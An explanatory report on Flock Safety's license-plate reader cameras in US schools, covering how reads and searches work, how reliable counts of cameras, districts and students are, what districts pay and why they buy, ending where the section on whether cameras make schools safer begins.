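# Flock Safety's license-plate cameras in US schools

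## What is a Flock camera, and how does it read a car?

*Flock Cameras Now Have Their Eye On Students* (Wieland, 2026), published November 21 on the car-news site Jalopnik, reports that more than 100 US public school systems and about 150 colleges and universities have Flock cameras. According to the article, the cameras cover hundreds of thousands of students, and some schools are already opting back out.

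Flock's cameras are automated license plate readers, or ALPRs. An ALPR uses a camera and software to photograph passing vehicles, turn their plates into text and store the text with the time and place. The technology dates to the mid-1970s in Britain, where it was used in terrorism investigations (Seets, 2026, *What We Know*, Pew Research Center). American police now use it widely. Unlike speed cameras, Flock's plate readers do not measure speed, according to the Town of Zionsville, Indiana.

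Flock Safety, the largest seller of these systems in the country, began in Atlanta in 2017. Its founders, Garrett Langley, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, built the first cameras by hand around Langley's dining room table. The first customers were homeowners associations, but the company soon turned to the police. About 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies are now customers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Businesses, apartment complexes, houses of worship and schools lease the cameras too. Langley, who is still chief executive, has said that neighborhoods, malls or hospitals might pay for a camera, but "we view the police department as our actual end-user". Stanley (2022) quotes his remarks in *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

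Flock has grown partly because its cameras don't need wiring. An outdoor camera used to cost far more than an indoor one because it needed power and data lines. Stanley describes how Flock avoided this with solar panels, wireless connections and image-recognition software that transmits only when there is something worth transmitting. A school can therefore put a camera at the far end of a parking lot without digging a trench. Investors put $275 million into the company in March 2025, at a valuation of $7.5 billion. About 270 employees left through a buyout program in October 2026, and in December Flock announced that it would lay off another 350.

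### Through the school gate

Suppose a high school senior drives a gray Honda with a roof rack into the student parking lot at 7:41 on a Tuesday morning, passing a Flock camera on a pole by the entrance. This is a typical location. *Georgia School System*, Flock Safety's case study of a district with more than 100 schools, describes placing cameras at parking lot entrances and exits and in other busy places to create what the company calls a "virtual gate".

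Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* explains that the camera is a small computer running a modified version of Android, the phone operating system. Its software monitors the scene continuously. When the Honda passes, the camera photographs it, normally from behind, because every state requires a rear plate. The camera holds the image briefly, then sends it wirelessly to storage that Flock rents from Amazon's cloud business.

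Software then turns the picture of the plate into text. According to Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states, including plates with stacked or undersized characters, and retrains them weekly as designs change. Each result carries a confidence score, the software's estimate of how likely the reading is to be correct.

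Other software identifies the vehicle's make, color and body type, along with anything that distinguishes it from similar cars, such as a roof rack, a bumper sticker, a dent or a missing hubcap. Flock calls the resulting profile a Vehicle Signature, and called it a "Vehicle Fingerprint" in older brochures.

The finished record is a read: one stored record of one vehicle passing one camera. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) has a list of what goes into it:

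- an image of the plate and an image of the vehicle
- the plate number and the issuing state
- the vehicle's characteristics
- the date, the time and the camera's location

There is no field for the driver's name.

Next the system compares the plate with hot lists, which are sets of plates that trigger an alert when a camera reads them. The main one comes from the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that includes stolen cars and wanted people. Others come from state watchlists and AMBER alerts for abducted children. According to Stanley, in 2022 the cameras downloaded the FBI list only twice a day, so a car could stay on their copy for hours after its owner had recovered it.

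Customers can add their own hot lists, which may matter more to a school than the FBI's. A Flock Safety sales sheet includes sample alerts for "Suspended Student Entered Campus" and "Known Sex Offender Alert" alongside one for a stolen vehicle. Flock Safety's *School Safety*, which markets the cameras to schools, describes alerts for "threat-listed vehicles". Stolen cars get onto the FBI's list through police reports, whereas someone at the school, or an officer working with it, has to enter a suspended student's plate.

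If the Honda's plate is on a list, the system checks that the issuing state also matches, discards the match if the confidence score is low, and otherwise sends an alert, typically within seconds. Langley calls an alert "a lead, not a conclusion", and an officer is supposed to look at the photograph and confirm the plate before acting, because the software sometimes misreads plates.

Most likely, the Honda is on no list and nobody receives an alert. Flock reports more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month, and Langley reports over 20,000 stolen cars detected in July 2026, or about one per million scans. Counting alerts for other reasons would raise that rate, but the great majority of scans are of cars nobody is looking for, and the system keeps those scans too.

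Flock keeps a camera's reads until the retention period runs out. For nine years the default was 30 days. On August 13, 2026, Langley cut it to seven, reasoning that when users search without a full plate, they do so within a week over 90% of the time. Seven days is only a recommended default, and existing customers keep the period they already had. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, for instance, delete their reads after 30 days, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* The customer chooses the period, within the limits of state law. In *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?*, Colwell (2026), who runs customer experience at Flock, advises customers to check the order form in their contract for the period. A school board can therefore decide how long to keep reads from its own cameras, but not reads from a camera on school land that the city police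 lease.

A rule in Amazon's storage service automatically erases each read when its retention period ends. Colwell writes that neither the customer nor Flock nor Amazon can recover it after that. There are exceptions for legal holds and for records the customer has a duty to preserve. A new function, Evidence Mode, also lets detectives set aside particular reads for an active investigation.

The senior's Honda passes a camera on the way into school and another on the way out each day, which makes ten reads in a school week. The database never holds more than about ten of these reads if it keeps them for seven days, but it holds a little over 40 if it keeps them for 30. That is enough to show which mornings the car came late and which days it didn't come at all.

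### Alerts now, searches later

Plate reads are used for alerts and searches, which affect different people. For an alert, somebody first puts a plate on a hot list, and the system then flags that car when a camera reads its plate. In a search, an officer enters a plate today and gets the reads that cameras made of it last week, when perhaps nobody had any interest in the driver. Searches are the reason for keeping reads of plates that aren't on a hot list.

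The searcher can enter a full, partial, or temporary plate. Flock requires the searcher to give a reason, which it stores in an audit log along with who searched and when. By the end of 2026, the company will also require a case code for every search by law enforcement, with a bypass for emergencies.

One read places a car at one gate at one moment. Several reads make an itinerary. Here is what a search for the Honda's plate might return for that Tuesday, if the searcher had access to all five (again invented) cameras:

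| Time | Camera | Whose camera |
|---|---|---|
| 7:41 a.m. | Student parking lot, entrance | School district |
| 3:12 p.m. | Student parking lot, exit | School district |
| 3:27 p.m. | Main road, beside a medical clinic | City police |
| 4:20 p.m. | Same road, opposite direction | City police |
| 4:38 p.m. | Entrance to an apartment complex | Property manager |

Although nobody followed the car, the five lines suggest a visit of under an hour somewhere near the clinic and then a trip home, or to a friend's. Repeating the search over several days would show a routine. According to Seets, networked plate readers with the right software can reconstruct where a vehicle has been over days or weeks. The table draws on three networks, each consisting of all the cameras that belong to one Flock customer, so it depends on the district, the police and the property manager having chosen to share.

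Flock Safety objects to the word "tracking". Its current explanatory page states that its plate reader "does not continuously track people or vehicles", and Colwell adds that each read is a single event on a specific roadway. This is literally true. The system has no record of where the Honda was between 3:27 and 4:20, and it may have been at the bakery next door to the clinic. But the gaps between reads shrink as customers install more cameras, and police who use the product do talk about tracking. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (2026) found a testimonial on Flock's own website in which a police major recalls that officers found suspects' vehicles with plate readers and "tracked them across the city".

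Some tools combine plate reads. Convoy analysis, which Government Technology described when Flock introduced it, lets an officer enter one plate and see which vehicles frequently travel with it. It is meant to find accomplices, such as the people in the second car that car thieves drive away in. Results from a school gate would need careful interpretation, since hundreds of cars arrive together every morning just because school is starting.

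### Searching without a plate

A vehicle description search lets users look for a car by make, color, damage, stickers or other visible features, and returns the matching reads. This is useful because witnesses rarely remember a plate but do remember details such as a ladder on a white pickup. Engadget gives the hypothetical examples of a green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker and a pickup with scratched paint and a dirt bike in the bed.

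Users first searched by fixed categories. Flock then added FreeForm, which accepts ordinary sentences. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* describes it as an enhancement to the Vehicle Fingerprint software. An operator at the Elk Grove police's information center told the company that finding the right car could mean looking through 6,000 hits, but that FreeForm brings up three.

The same convenience worries civil liberties groups. Stanley pointed out in 2022, before FreeForm, that a system that records bumper stickers would presumably let someone search for every car with a particular political sticker. Nothing technical prevents such a search, because a sticker is a visible feature like a dent. Whether the search is proper depends on the rules and on whoever checks the audit log.

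FreeForm can also search for people, which matters for schools. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* includes the sample query "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Flock says that results about people come from video cameras the customer has connected, while results about vehicles also come from plate readers. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have run at least hundreds of searches for people, including one for a "person on skateboard" and some that mention the target's race.

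### What else Flock sells

Besides plate readers, Flock Safety offers video cameras, mobile trailers that carry them, gunshot detectors, drones, and software that connects these products. Their capabilities differ a good deal, and a news story about "Flock cameras" may concern something other than a plate reader.

The video cameras record continuously, and some, sold as Condor, can follow a person. The audio detector, Raven, listens for gunfire, fireworks and car crashes. BGR reports that it saves a three-second clip when it recognizes one of these sounds and that, according to Flock, it never holds more than 50 seconds of audio. Flock also planned to have Raven detect human distress, and advertised a scream as an example, but has suspended that feature, Techdirt reported. The drones can fly from a dock to the location of a 911 call or a plate reader alert and send back live video.

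Newer software draws on several of these sources at once. OS Investigate, which WIRED reconstructed from files exposed on Flock's login pages, can search for vehicles by behavior alone, such as visiting three or more shops in three days. It can then attach names, addresses and relatives to a plate. Flock told WIRED that the tool is still in development with a small group of police partners and is separate from the plate reader product, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. However, the vehicle scans it uses are still plate reader data.

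Flock has also described plate readers that do more than record vehicles. An older page for a short-range model, Flock Safety's *License Plate Recognition*, advertised the detection of people in restricted areas at specified times. On another sheet, Flock tells buyers that its plate readers capture only vehicle data, "not people", next to a sample screen that reads "PERSON DETECTED". The ACLU has reported that Flock announced police would be able to request live feeds or 15-second clips from plate readers. Flock now says that customers cannot access a live video feed from a plate reader, but that statement does not address clips.

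### On foot, at the wheel, in the pickup line

A plate reader creates no read for a pupil who walks through the gate, because there is no plate. Flock Safety's *How Flock Protects and Manages Data* lists biometric data, driver information and facial recognition data among the data the system does not collect. BGR notes that the cameras capture drivers and pedestrians along with vehicles, so a pupil who crosses behind the Honda could still appear in its photograph, but would have no searchable entry of their own. A pupil on a bicycle is less clear, since BGR includes bicycles among the things Flock's software catalogs. If the school has connected video cameras to FreeForm, a pupil on foot becomes searchable by clothing, regardless of what the plate reader records.

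Each time a student drives past a camera, the system records the plate, the car, the time and the gate. edCircuit's *Flock Cameras in Schools*, an article for educators, describes the result as a searchable record of which vehicles enter campus and when. The system does not record who was driving, so it cannot tell apart two siblings who share a car. But police can look up the registered owner, who for a 17-year-old's car may well be a parent. The school may not need the police to identify a student, because a high school that issues parking permits generally has a list of which student drives which car. An assistant principal could therefore connect a read to a particular student who was late, while an officer in another state would see only the car in the same read.

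A parent who drives to drop-off and pickup can generate as many reads as a student driver, or more, and may not know the camera is there. Each read records the car but not the child in the back seat. That could change depending on what schools connect to the cameras. The Record's *Schools are next for Flock Safety's automatic license place reader cameras* reported that Raptor Technologies, a school safety company, has said it will build Flock's cameras into a product for managing dismissal. A plate is of little use at dismissal unless someone has already entered which child goes home in which car.

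## How many cameras and school systems are there, and how reliable are the counts?

Wieland's November article gives three national figures: more than 145,000 cameras, more than 100 public school systems and hundreds of thousands of students. The camera count is plausible as a total for all makers of plate readers, but probably too high for Flock alone. The school system count matches a figure from February, so it isn't evidence of growth since then. The student count is about right if it means students enrolled in districts that have cameras, though far fewer of them drive their own cars past one.

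### The cameras

Flock and its competitors don't publish the locations of their cameras, as SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* explains. The only ways to get a total are to rely on Flock's own figure, look for cameras on the street, or obtain Flock's internal records, and people have tried all three.

Flock told Axios in August 2026 that it had over 120,000 cameras (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*). Ten months earlier, it was claiming more than 80,000, according to the University of Washington's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025).

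A security lapse made it possible to check Flock's own figures for the size of its network. Joshua Michael, a cybersecurity researcher, reported finding an access token on Flock's servers in November 2025 that let him query the company's device records without logging in. He downloaded the records that December and later turned them into a public map. The Intercept reported that the map showed more than 170,000 cameras and more than 130,000 other devices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Flock Surveillance Map by Researcher Shows About 300,000 Devices, Draws Takedown Bid* (2026). If those numbers are right, Flock had greatly understated the size of its network.

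Flock's camera count was about right, according to DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026). The file it analyzes has 335,701 entries, but about a third are marked as devices that Flock had only planned or had already taken out of service. Without those, and counting only the plate reader models, the total is 123,638. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras, so it had no motive to defend the company's figure.

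Volunteers who spot a plate reader add it to an online map. On August 20, 2026, DeFlock's map listed 133,607 cameras and FlockHopper's listed 132,225, SlashGear reports. Both maps cover all makers, including Flock's rivals such as Axon and Motorola Solutions. About 82% of the cameras on DeFlock, or around 110,000, were Flock's.

The Pew Research Center's count also depends on volunteers. Seets took the camera locations from OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit, using the Overpass API, a public tool that extracts every object of a chosen kind. The analysis counted more than 100,000 Flock plate readers, excluding the company's video cameras and other makers' readers. DeFlock's volunteers also record cameras in OpenStreetMap, so Pew's number is not an independent check on DeFlock's. The two counts are consistent, since most of the difference between them is other makers' cameras.

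Volunteer maps omit cameras that nobody has noticed and may still show cameras that a city has removed. They are also a poor guide to how fast the network is growing. DeFlock had mapped just over 76,000 plate readers in February, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), so its total rose by about three quarters in six months. But Flock's records show that the company alone already had more than 120,000 cameras in service the previous December, so much of the rise must come from volunteers finding existing cameras.

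In February, The 74, a nonprofit education news organization, reported about 90,000 Flock cameras on 7,000 networks without naming a source. These figures are similar to what a single nationwide search can reach. In 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 plate readers on 6,809 networks at once, according to Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding*. A total based on such a search would leave out every network whose owner doesn't share its data. Flock's device records suggest that 90,000 was already too low in February, so the 60% growth in nine months implied by comparing it with November's 145,000 probably didn't happen.

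The total of 145,000 appears to cover license plate readers from all makers, not just Flock. By the fall, volunteer counts for the whole industry were close to that number. Axios' *Where Flock cameras and other license plate readers are watching* (2026) took a figure of about 140,000 from the Finding Flock map in early September, and by the end of that month the map on DeFlock The USA had 142,848 active cameras, of which 115,062 were Flock's. Wieland's opening sentence also covers both Flock cameras and "other AI-powered automatic license plate readers".

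Flock alone could conceivably have reached 145,000 cameras. Its records listed another 41,281 as planned, and a spokesperson said that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, TechSpot reported. But the company would have had to add almost 25,000 cameras in the three months after it spoke to Axios, unless "over 120,000" was a very loose figure. DeFlock The USA's *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026) still used the lower figure on December 5.

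Industry-wide totals are easily mistaken for Flock totals because many people now call any plate reader a Flock camera. In the summary of *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US*, Popa (2026) reports over 100,000 Flock cameras, but the article itself describes over 100,000 plate readers, the vast majority made by Flock.

| 2026 | Source | Cameras | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeFlock, in Michigan Public | over 76,000 | all |
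| February | The 74 | some 90,000 | Flock |
| August | Flock, in Axios | over 120,000 | Flock |
| August | DeFlock, in SlashGear | 133,607 | all |
| September | DeFlock The USA | 142,848 | all |
| November | Seets | over 100,000 | Flock |
| November | Wieland | over 145,000 | probably all |

School cameras are a tiny part of any of these totals. The Alvin Independent School District, south of Houston, has eight Flock cameras for 30,000 students, according to The 74. The Licking Heights district in Ohio began with four, edCircuit reports. Even if 100 school systems had 20 cameras each, those 2,000 cameras would be less than 2% of Flock's network. The national total matters to schools mainly because it indicates how many other cameras a student's car may pass off campus.

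### The school systems

In February 2026, The 74 reported, citing government procurement records, that more than 100 public school systems had installed Flock devices. In November, Wieland also gave the number as over 100 public school systems. Wieland's figure is likely The 74's, by then nine months old, because both use the same round number and the same slightly unusual term.

The figure was "more than 100" school systems in both months, so the number could have grown rapidly, stayed the same or even fallen slightly between them. The figure is also only a minimum, and would be true of 101 school systems or 400. A reader could easily take it for news, because the headline of the November article is that Flock cameras "now" have their eye on students.

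Individual districts provide some evidence of expansion. Alvin started buying its cameras in 2023. In August 2026, *Clark County School District has tapped into Flock license plate reader cameras* (Aldrete, 2026) described Flock's move into schools as a "little-discussed expansion" and reported on emails that show a push to keep adding features. The Clark County district, which includes Las Vegas, is one of the largest in the country. But other districts have since ended their contracts, and a few districts joining or leaving can't establish a national trend.

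The federal National Center for Education Statistics lists roughly 13,000 regular public school districts. If the true number with Flock cameras were 100, that would be under 1% of them.

Any gap between 100 and the true number depends on what procurement records contain. These records are good evidence that a district bought something from Flock, because someone had to approve and pay for the purchase, but weaker evidence that a camera is at a school gate today.

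The biggest gap in the count is cameras that school districts don't own. The ACLU's *Get The Flock Off Campus*, a toolkit for students, advises them to find out whether the school, the district, the city or the local police department owns the cameras on their campus. If the city police own the camera at the entrance to the parking lot where the senior parks the gray Honda, it reads the car's plate every morning just as a district camera would, but the district has bought nothing and so isn't counted among the 100. The same is true of a camera on a public road opposite the school, which the district may not know about.

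A free trial, a gift or a purchase by a parents' group can also put cameras on school grounds without appearing in the district's purchasing records. If a district buys through a reseller, a search for Flock's name may miss the order.

Other errors make the count too high. A purchase order stays in the records even after the district lets the contract lapse and the company removes the cameras. Some orders may be for other Flock products, such as gunshot detectors. Researchers can find and remove these cases by checking each contract or calling each district, but they can't identify them from procurement records alone.

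The errors probably don't cancel out. Ended contracts can remove only some of the known buyers from the count, but cameras owned by cities and police could be near schools in any of the other 12,900 districts. Flock has more cameras than the United States has public schools, which number somewhat fewer than 100,000, and many of those cameras must be on roads that families use to get to school. "More than 100" is best read as a minimum for the number of school systems that have bought from Flock, and it is certainly too low for the number whose school traffic Flock cameras record.

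Wieland puts the number of colleges at about 150. Earlier in the year, The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of the Deportation Wars* reported that 75 had been publicly identified as having Flock contracts. The number may have risen because colleges signed new contracts, but it may also have risen because more people were looking for old ones, as with the volunteer maps. The country has somewhat under 4,000 degree-granting colleges, so 150 would be about 4% of them, several times the known share of school districts. The higher share isn't surprising, since many colleges have their own police departments and large parking operations.

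### The students

The figure of "hundreds of thousands" of students follows almost automatically from the number of school systems. American public schools have about 49 million pupils in those 13,000 districts, or around 3,700 per district, so a hundred districts of average size would have about 370,000 pupils.

Adding up known districts leads to a similar number:

- Clark County has more than 250,000 pupils.
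- The Georgia district in Flock's case study has more than 100 schools, which at the national average of about 500 pupils per school means at least 50,000.
- Alvin has 30,000.

These three have 330,000 pupils or more. Most of them are in Clark County, though, and the phrase "tapped into" in Aldrete's headline could describe a district that uses other agencies' cameras as well as one that owns them. The other two districts have at least 80,000 pupils, so the remaining districts on the list would need to average only about 1,200 each to bring the total to 200,000 without Clark County. The figure is therefore reliable as a statement about enrollment. It could be too low, since a few more districts as large as Clark County would bring the total above a million.

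Enrollment, however, is a poor measure of how many students the cameras record, because most schoolchildren are too young to drive. Wieland's headline nonetheless describes the students as "under surveillance", which suggests that each has a record in the database.

A count based on enrollment includes pupils who don't drive to school, and at an elementary school that is all of them. For example, a high school might have 1,600 pupils, 400 of whom drive themselves, and a camera at the only entrance to its parking lot. The enrollment count would include all 1,600, but on a normal day the camera would read the plates of at most 400 student cars. Another 500 pupils might arrive as passengers, who don't appear in the reads. The remaining 700 would come by bus or on foot. The camera may read a bus's plate, but the read doesn't show how many pupils are aboard.

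Districts don't always have cameras at every school. The four in Licking Heights were around the high school and the middle school, so the district's enrollment at the time included younger children whose schools had none. Alvin's eight cameras can't cover every entrance used by its 30,000 students.

A student without a car might also be under surveillance in a broader sense. If a parent's car stops at the same elementary school at 8:05 every morning, anyone who knows the family can infer where the child probably is. By this broader definition, the count should include students who regularly come by car but exclude most who walk or take the bus, unless the school has connected video cameras that can search for people.

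A count of students also leaves out the teachers, parents, cafeteria workers and delivery drivers who pass the same cameras. A teacher who parks at school every day for years may generate more plate reads than any student. The 74 found that some cameras in school networks are on utility poles at intersections or along busy commercial streets, where many of the drivers they record may have no connection with a school.

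## Why do school districts buy the cameras, and what do they pay?

On September 22, 2022, the school board of Fulton County, Georgia, voted to buy 218 license plate readers from Flock for $626,300. Fulton is the state's fourth-largest district, with about 90,000 students. The cameras were for campus entrances and the district's support, maintenance and administrative centers, according to Axios' *Fulton schools to get license plate readers*.

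The vote came four months after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. After the shooting, Fulton's superintendent, Mike Looney, reconvened a safety committee, whose roughly 20 suggestions included plate readers, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The board approved a larger sum that night, $795,000, for over 2,400 alarms that alert officials when an outside door hasn't closed.

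Looney wanted the cameras to alert police when someone arrived who had been convicted of a sex crime, banned from school grounds, or ordered by a court to stay away after bringing a weapon, according to Cooper in *School board approves new license plate readers on school campuses*. He also said the district had tested the cameras successfully. After the vote, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted him telling the board that "just about every municipality in Fulton County" already used them. But he didn't promise that they would stop a shooting. "We can't give everybody the assurance that nothing will happen," he told a local television station, whose story Flock Safety reposted a week later as *Fulton County Schools to Install Flock Cameras Across All Schools* (2022).

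The district paid for the cameras with money from a one-cent local sales tax for education. Georgia reserves this tax for capital projects and debt, so the district couldn't have spent the money directly on teachers' salaries. The price works out to $2,873 per camera and about $7 per student.

The ACLU of Georgia objected before the vote. Its policy counsel, Ben Lynde, told the board that it owed the public more information and a chance to respond, according to Shedlock, who writes for the organization. Lynde also warned that the cameras would harm Black families most. More than a quarter of Black adults in Georgia have a felony conviction, he said, and a parent with a record might draw police attention just for dropping off a child.

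The district said it would own the data, delete it after 30 days, share it only with law enforcement, and not use the cameras for minor traffic or parking violations. These promises don't address Lynde's example, because he was worried about law enforcement. How realistic his example is depends on which plates are on the hot lists. An old conviction doesn't by itself put a plate on the FBI's list, but a district can add its own plates, and Shedlock notes that school officials never defined the "serious offenses" they meant.

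It is unclear whether Fulton still runs the cameras in 2026.

### The price of a camera

Customers pay Flock an annual subscription. Cleveland's school district has paid $603,000 a year for 201 readers at 70 buildings, or $3,000 per reader, according to Signal Cleveland's *CMSD faces questions about its 201 Flock license plate readers*. Most of the buildings have one reader at the entrance and one at the exit. The city of Cleveland pays $2,500 for each of its own 100 readers.

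The Alvin district in Texas has bought far less, spending more than $50,000 on eight devices since 2023, according to The 74's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026). If it had all eight for about two and a half years, it paid around $2,500 a year for each.

| District | Cameras | Students per camera | Reported cost | Cost per camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
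| Fulton County, Georgia | 218 | about 410 | $626,300 | $2,873 |
| Cleveland, Ohio | 201 | – | $603,000 a year | $3,000 a year |
| Alvin, Texas | 8 | 3,750 | over $50,000 since 2023 | over $6,250 since 2023 |

Fulton's price per camera is close to what the other districts pay per year, so its $626,300 probably covered about one year of service. If so, keeping the cameras until 2026 would have cost the district around $2.5 million.

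Even so, $3,000 is not much for a school security budget. It is roughly what a security guard earns in a month, and a camera also runs on nights and weekends. Flock Safety's main sales page for schools, *Flock for Campus Security*, promises "peace of mind without adding staff or infrastructure".

### Grants that run out

Often a district doesn't pay for its first cameras. In September 2023, Ohio's attorney general offered school districts $4 million, up to $30,000 each, for technology that links them to the police. *AG Yost to Award Grants for Streamlined Threat Response at Schools* (Ohio Attorney General, 2023) listed plate reader alerts for the cars of registered sex offenders as an example of what districts could buy.

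Worthington, a district near Columbus, received a state safety grant the following spring. The grant covered $30,000 of a $35,000 project to put Flock cameras at the main entrances and exits of four high school sites, according to Worthington Schools' *High School Entrance Security Cameras (Flock System)* (2026). The amount and timing suggest the grant came from the attorney general's program, in which case Worthington got the maximum. Kenston Local Schools, another Ohio district, reports a $20,000 grant from the attorney general to install Flock cameras. Licking Heights also got its first four cameras through a state grant, in the summer of 2023, according to Flock Safety.

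A grant makes it easy for a district to start using the cameras because it risks little of its own money, but the decision is harder when the grant ends. Cleveland received nearly $1.3 million from the state in 2023 for installation and two years of service, according to Government Technology's *Cleveland Residents Call Upon Schools to Remove Flock Cameras*. Two years of service at the current price would cost $1.2 million, so installation was probably a small part of the total, and already having the cameras installed would save the district little at renewal.

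When the grant money ran out, Cleveland's schools began paying the full cost of the cameras while laying off teachers and closing buildings. A residents' group called Flock No pointed out that the district was paying for cameras at schools it was about to close. Lamont Dodson, the district's security chief, said he would prefer to keep those cameras because they help his staff watch vacant property. In October 2026, after pushback from activists, officials said they would not extend the contract, according to Morris (2026), in *Activists cheer Cleveland schools decision not to extend Flock camera contract*.

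### What districts hope to learn from a plate

Uvalde prompted Fulton's purchase, but much of what districts describe is more ordinary. Their reasons, and the ones Flock suggests to them, fall into five groups:

- Stolen or wanted vehicles. Dodson said that Cleveland's schools first installed the cameras because thieves were taking employees' cars from the parking lots, and the district had too little information to give the police.
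- People barred from campus, such as expelled students, trespassers and some sex offenders.
- Custody disputes. Flock advertises alerts for the arrival of a non-custodial parent, though Fulton and Cleveland didn't give this as a reason.
- Missing children. A Cleveland spokesperson said that the cameras had helped identify vehicles connected with AMBER alerts.
- Evidence after an incident. Cleveland's cameras have helped police with break-ins, vandalism and street takeovers in school parking lots, according to Dodson.

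Police lists already cover stolen cars and AMBER alerts, and searches of stored plate reads provide evidence after an incident. Flock Safety argues that this evidence is especially useful at schools because young witnesses may not think to write down a plate number.

The district's own hot list is for people who concern the school but may not be wanted by anyone else. In Licking Heights, for example, a man tried to steal construction equipment from school property, got stuck and was cited for trespassing. When he came back a week later, a Flock camera alerted a school security official, who called the police, 10TV reported.

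To keep a custom hot list accurate, the school has to know which car each person drives and remove the plate when a suspension ends or a court changes an order. Custody cases are particularly awkward. If a court lets a father collect his daughter only on Fridays, an alert about his car is useful on a Tuesday, but on a Friday it could send staff out to stop a parent who is allowed to be there. If he comes in his sister's car, there is no alert on either day.

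Flock also offers schools alerts when "unfamiliar vehicles" arrive. This reverses the usual hot list, since the school would need to list familiar cars and would receive an alert for every other car. At most schools, those alerts would include many for grandparents and delivery drivers.

The districts' evidence is mostly examples, and none of it shows that the cameras reduce crime. When Fulton was buying its cameras, Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, warned that plate readers aren't always accurate and take resources to maintain.

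### How Flock reaches schools

Local police can help persuade school districts to buy Flock's cameras. Brian Evans, the safety supervisor at Licking Heights, already had door alerts and more than 500 video cameras, but he wanted to know immediately when someone who posed a risk came onto school property. Police in nearby Pataskala told him they had recently installed Flock's plate readers, according to Flock Safety. A district that buys the same system as its police department can share alerts and searches with officers who already know how to use it.

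Flock also approaches schools directly. Aldrete obtained emails that show it pursuing the Clark County School District in Nevada throughout 2025. The first came in February from a Flock representative who had been a Las Vegas police officer. An earlier agreement with the district had expired, and the representative wanted to "keep the conversation open". In April, the company suggested that the district pay for the cameras with a local grant for anti-terrorism and emergency preparedness, and in May it suggested a Justice Department grant for school safety.

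After a meeting, the representative sent quotes for a "school safety package" of two plate readers and a motorized video camera, along with information about a mobile trailer with cameras and flashing lights. The trailer would cost an estimated $25,000 a year, about as much as eight of Cleveland's plate readers. The school police also circulated a separate quote for 40 plate readers and 20 other cameras. Flock recommends this kind of expansion in its marketing to schools, suggesting that they start with plate readers and then add gunshot detection and video.

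Clark County's school police used Flock cameras that other agencies and businesses in the Las Vegas area had agreed to share. A Flock representative said that an existing agreement covered this at no extra cost. The district never put Flock cameras on its own property, so its students shouldn't be counted among those whose districts have bought them. The district paused its use of the system in August 2026, and its police said in October that they wouldn't pursue a contract, according to *Clark County school police say it won't pursue contract with Flock* (Hernandez, 2026).

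Access to other customers' cameras is a large part of what Flock sells. The 74 found marketing material in the Alvin district's files that promised "access to available cameras in your community and beyond your jurisdiction". With access to the city's cameras as well as the district's own, school police may be able to find out where a car went after it left campus. Jason Elfberg, commander of Clark County's school investigations bureau, argued in an email that officers would be able to track suspects across all the Flock cameras in the valley.

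Sharing can work in both directions, so other agencies may be able to search the school's cameras. Alvin's eight cameras were searched more than 733,000 times in about a month.

### Plate readers in the pickup line

In July 2025, Flock announced an agreement with Raptor Technologies, a school safety company, to connect Flock's cameras to Raptor's dismissal product, DismissalSafe. According to Flock Safety (2025), a camera reads each plate as the car enters school grounds, and the software compares the plate with a database of approved pickups. The school can then match the child to the right car.

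Shortening the pickup line gives a school a different reason to buy the cameras. A banned visitor may come once a year or never, but the pickup line forms every afternoon, and the wait annoys nearly everyone. A district might find it easier to defend a camera that saves parents ten minutes than one used to look for suspects.

It could also let the school go directly from a camera's read of a parent's car to a child's name, by matching the plate to a list of approved pickups. Flock didn't explain in its announcement whether the two companies would store this information together or whether police could search it.

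Raptor works with some 60,000 schools, but that is the number of potential customers, not the number using plate readers. Flock named no participating school in its announcement and gave no rollout date. It is unclear whether any school has used the two products together since.

Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticized the agreement when The Record reported it. She said schools tend to adopt such technologies without consulting parents or asking for their consent.

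### Who decides, and what parents hear

A school board normally approves the contract, but the idea usually comes from someone else. In Fulton, the superintendent brought it to the board after his safety committee suggested it. In Cleveland, Dodson asked the chief executive and the board to renew. In Clark County, Elfberg pressed for the cameras, writing in one email that "we need to get this stuff up and running".

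These officials are responsible for security, and they see the cases in which a plate number would have helped. They are less likely to see what else the district could do with the money. A school board is supposed to weigh those other uses, ideally in public and with some evidence that the cameras work.

Fulton's board voted after press coverage and a public objection, but Cleveland's approved a year of service for $603,000 without discussing it. According to Signal Cleveland's *CMSD board will conduct less business in public meetings*, the contract was one of 15 resolutions on a consent agenda, which a board passes in a single vote. The chair explained the new format and the board voted, all in less than two minutes. Residents had no way to ask for a separate discussion, and they can't vote the members out because the mayor appoints them.

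Officials can give families wrong information. Cleveland's officials said the district shared its license-plate reads with local police but not with Flock's national network. An audit later found that outside agencies had searched the data 130,000 times, according to Wild (2026) in *CMSD said outside agencies searched its Flock data 130,000 times*.

Decisions about sharing may never reach the board. The 74 found that in the Huffman district near Houston, the campus police chief's administrative assistant gave the US Border Patrol access to the school's plate readers. When a district uses other agencies' cameras for free, the board may have no purchase to approve. Clark County had access for at least two years before Aldrete's report. The school police's written rules for using it took effect the same day her newspaper requested the records.

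## Do the cameras make schools safer?

License-plate cameras probably can't stop most school attacks. They have helped police find suspects after a crime, though Flock's figures on how often this happens are unreliable. They may also reduce car theft a little, but nobody has shown this at schools.

### Could an alert stop an attack?

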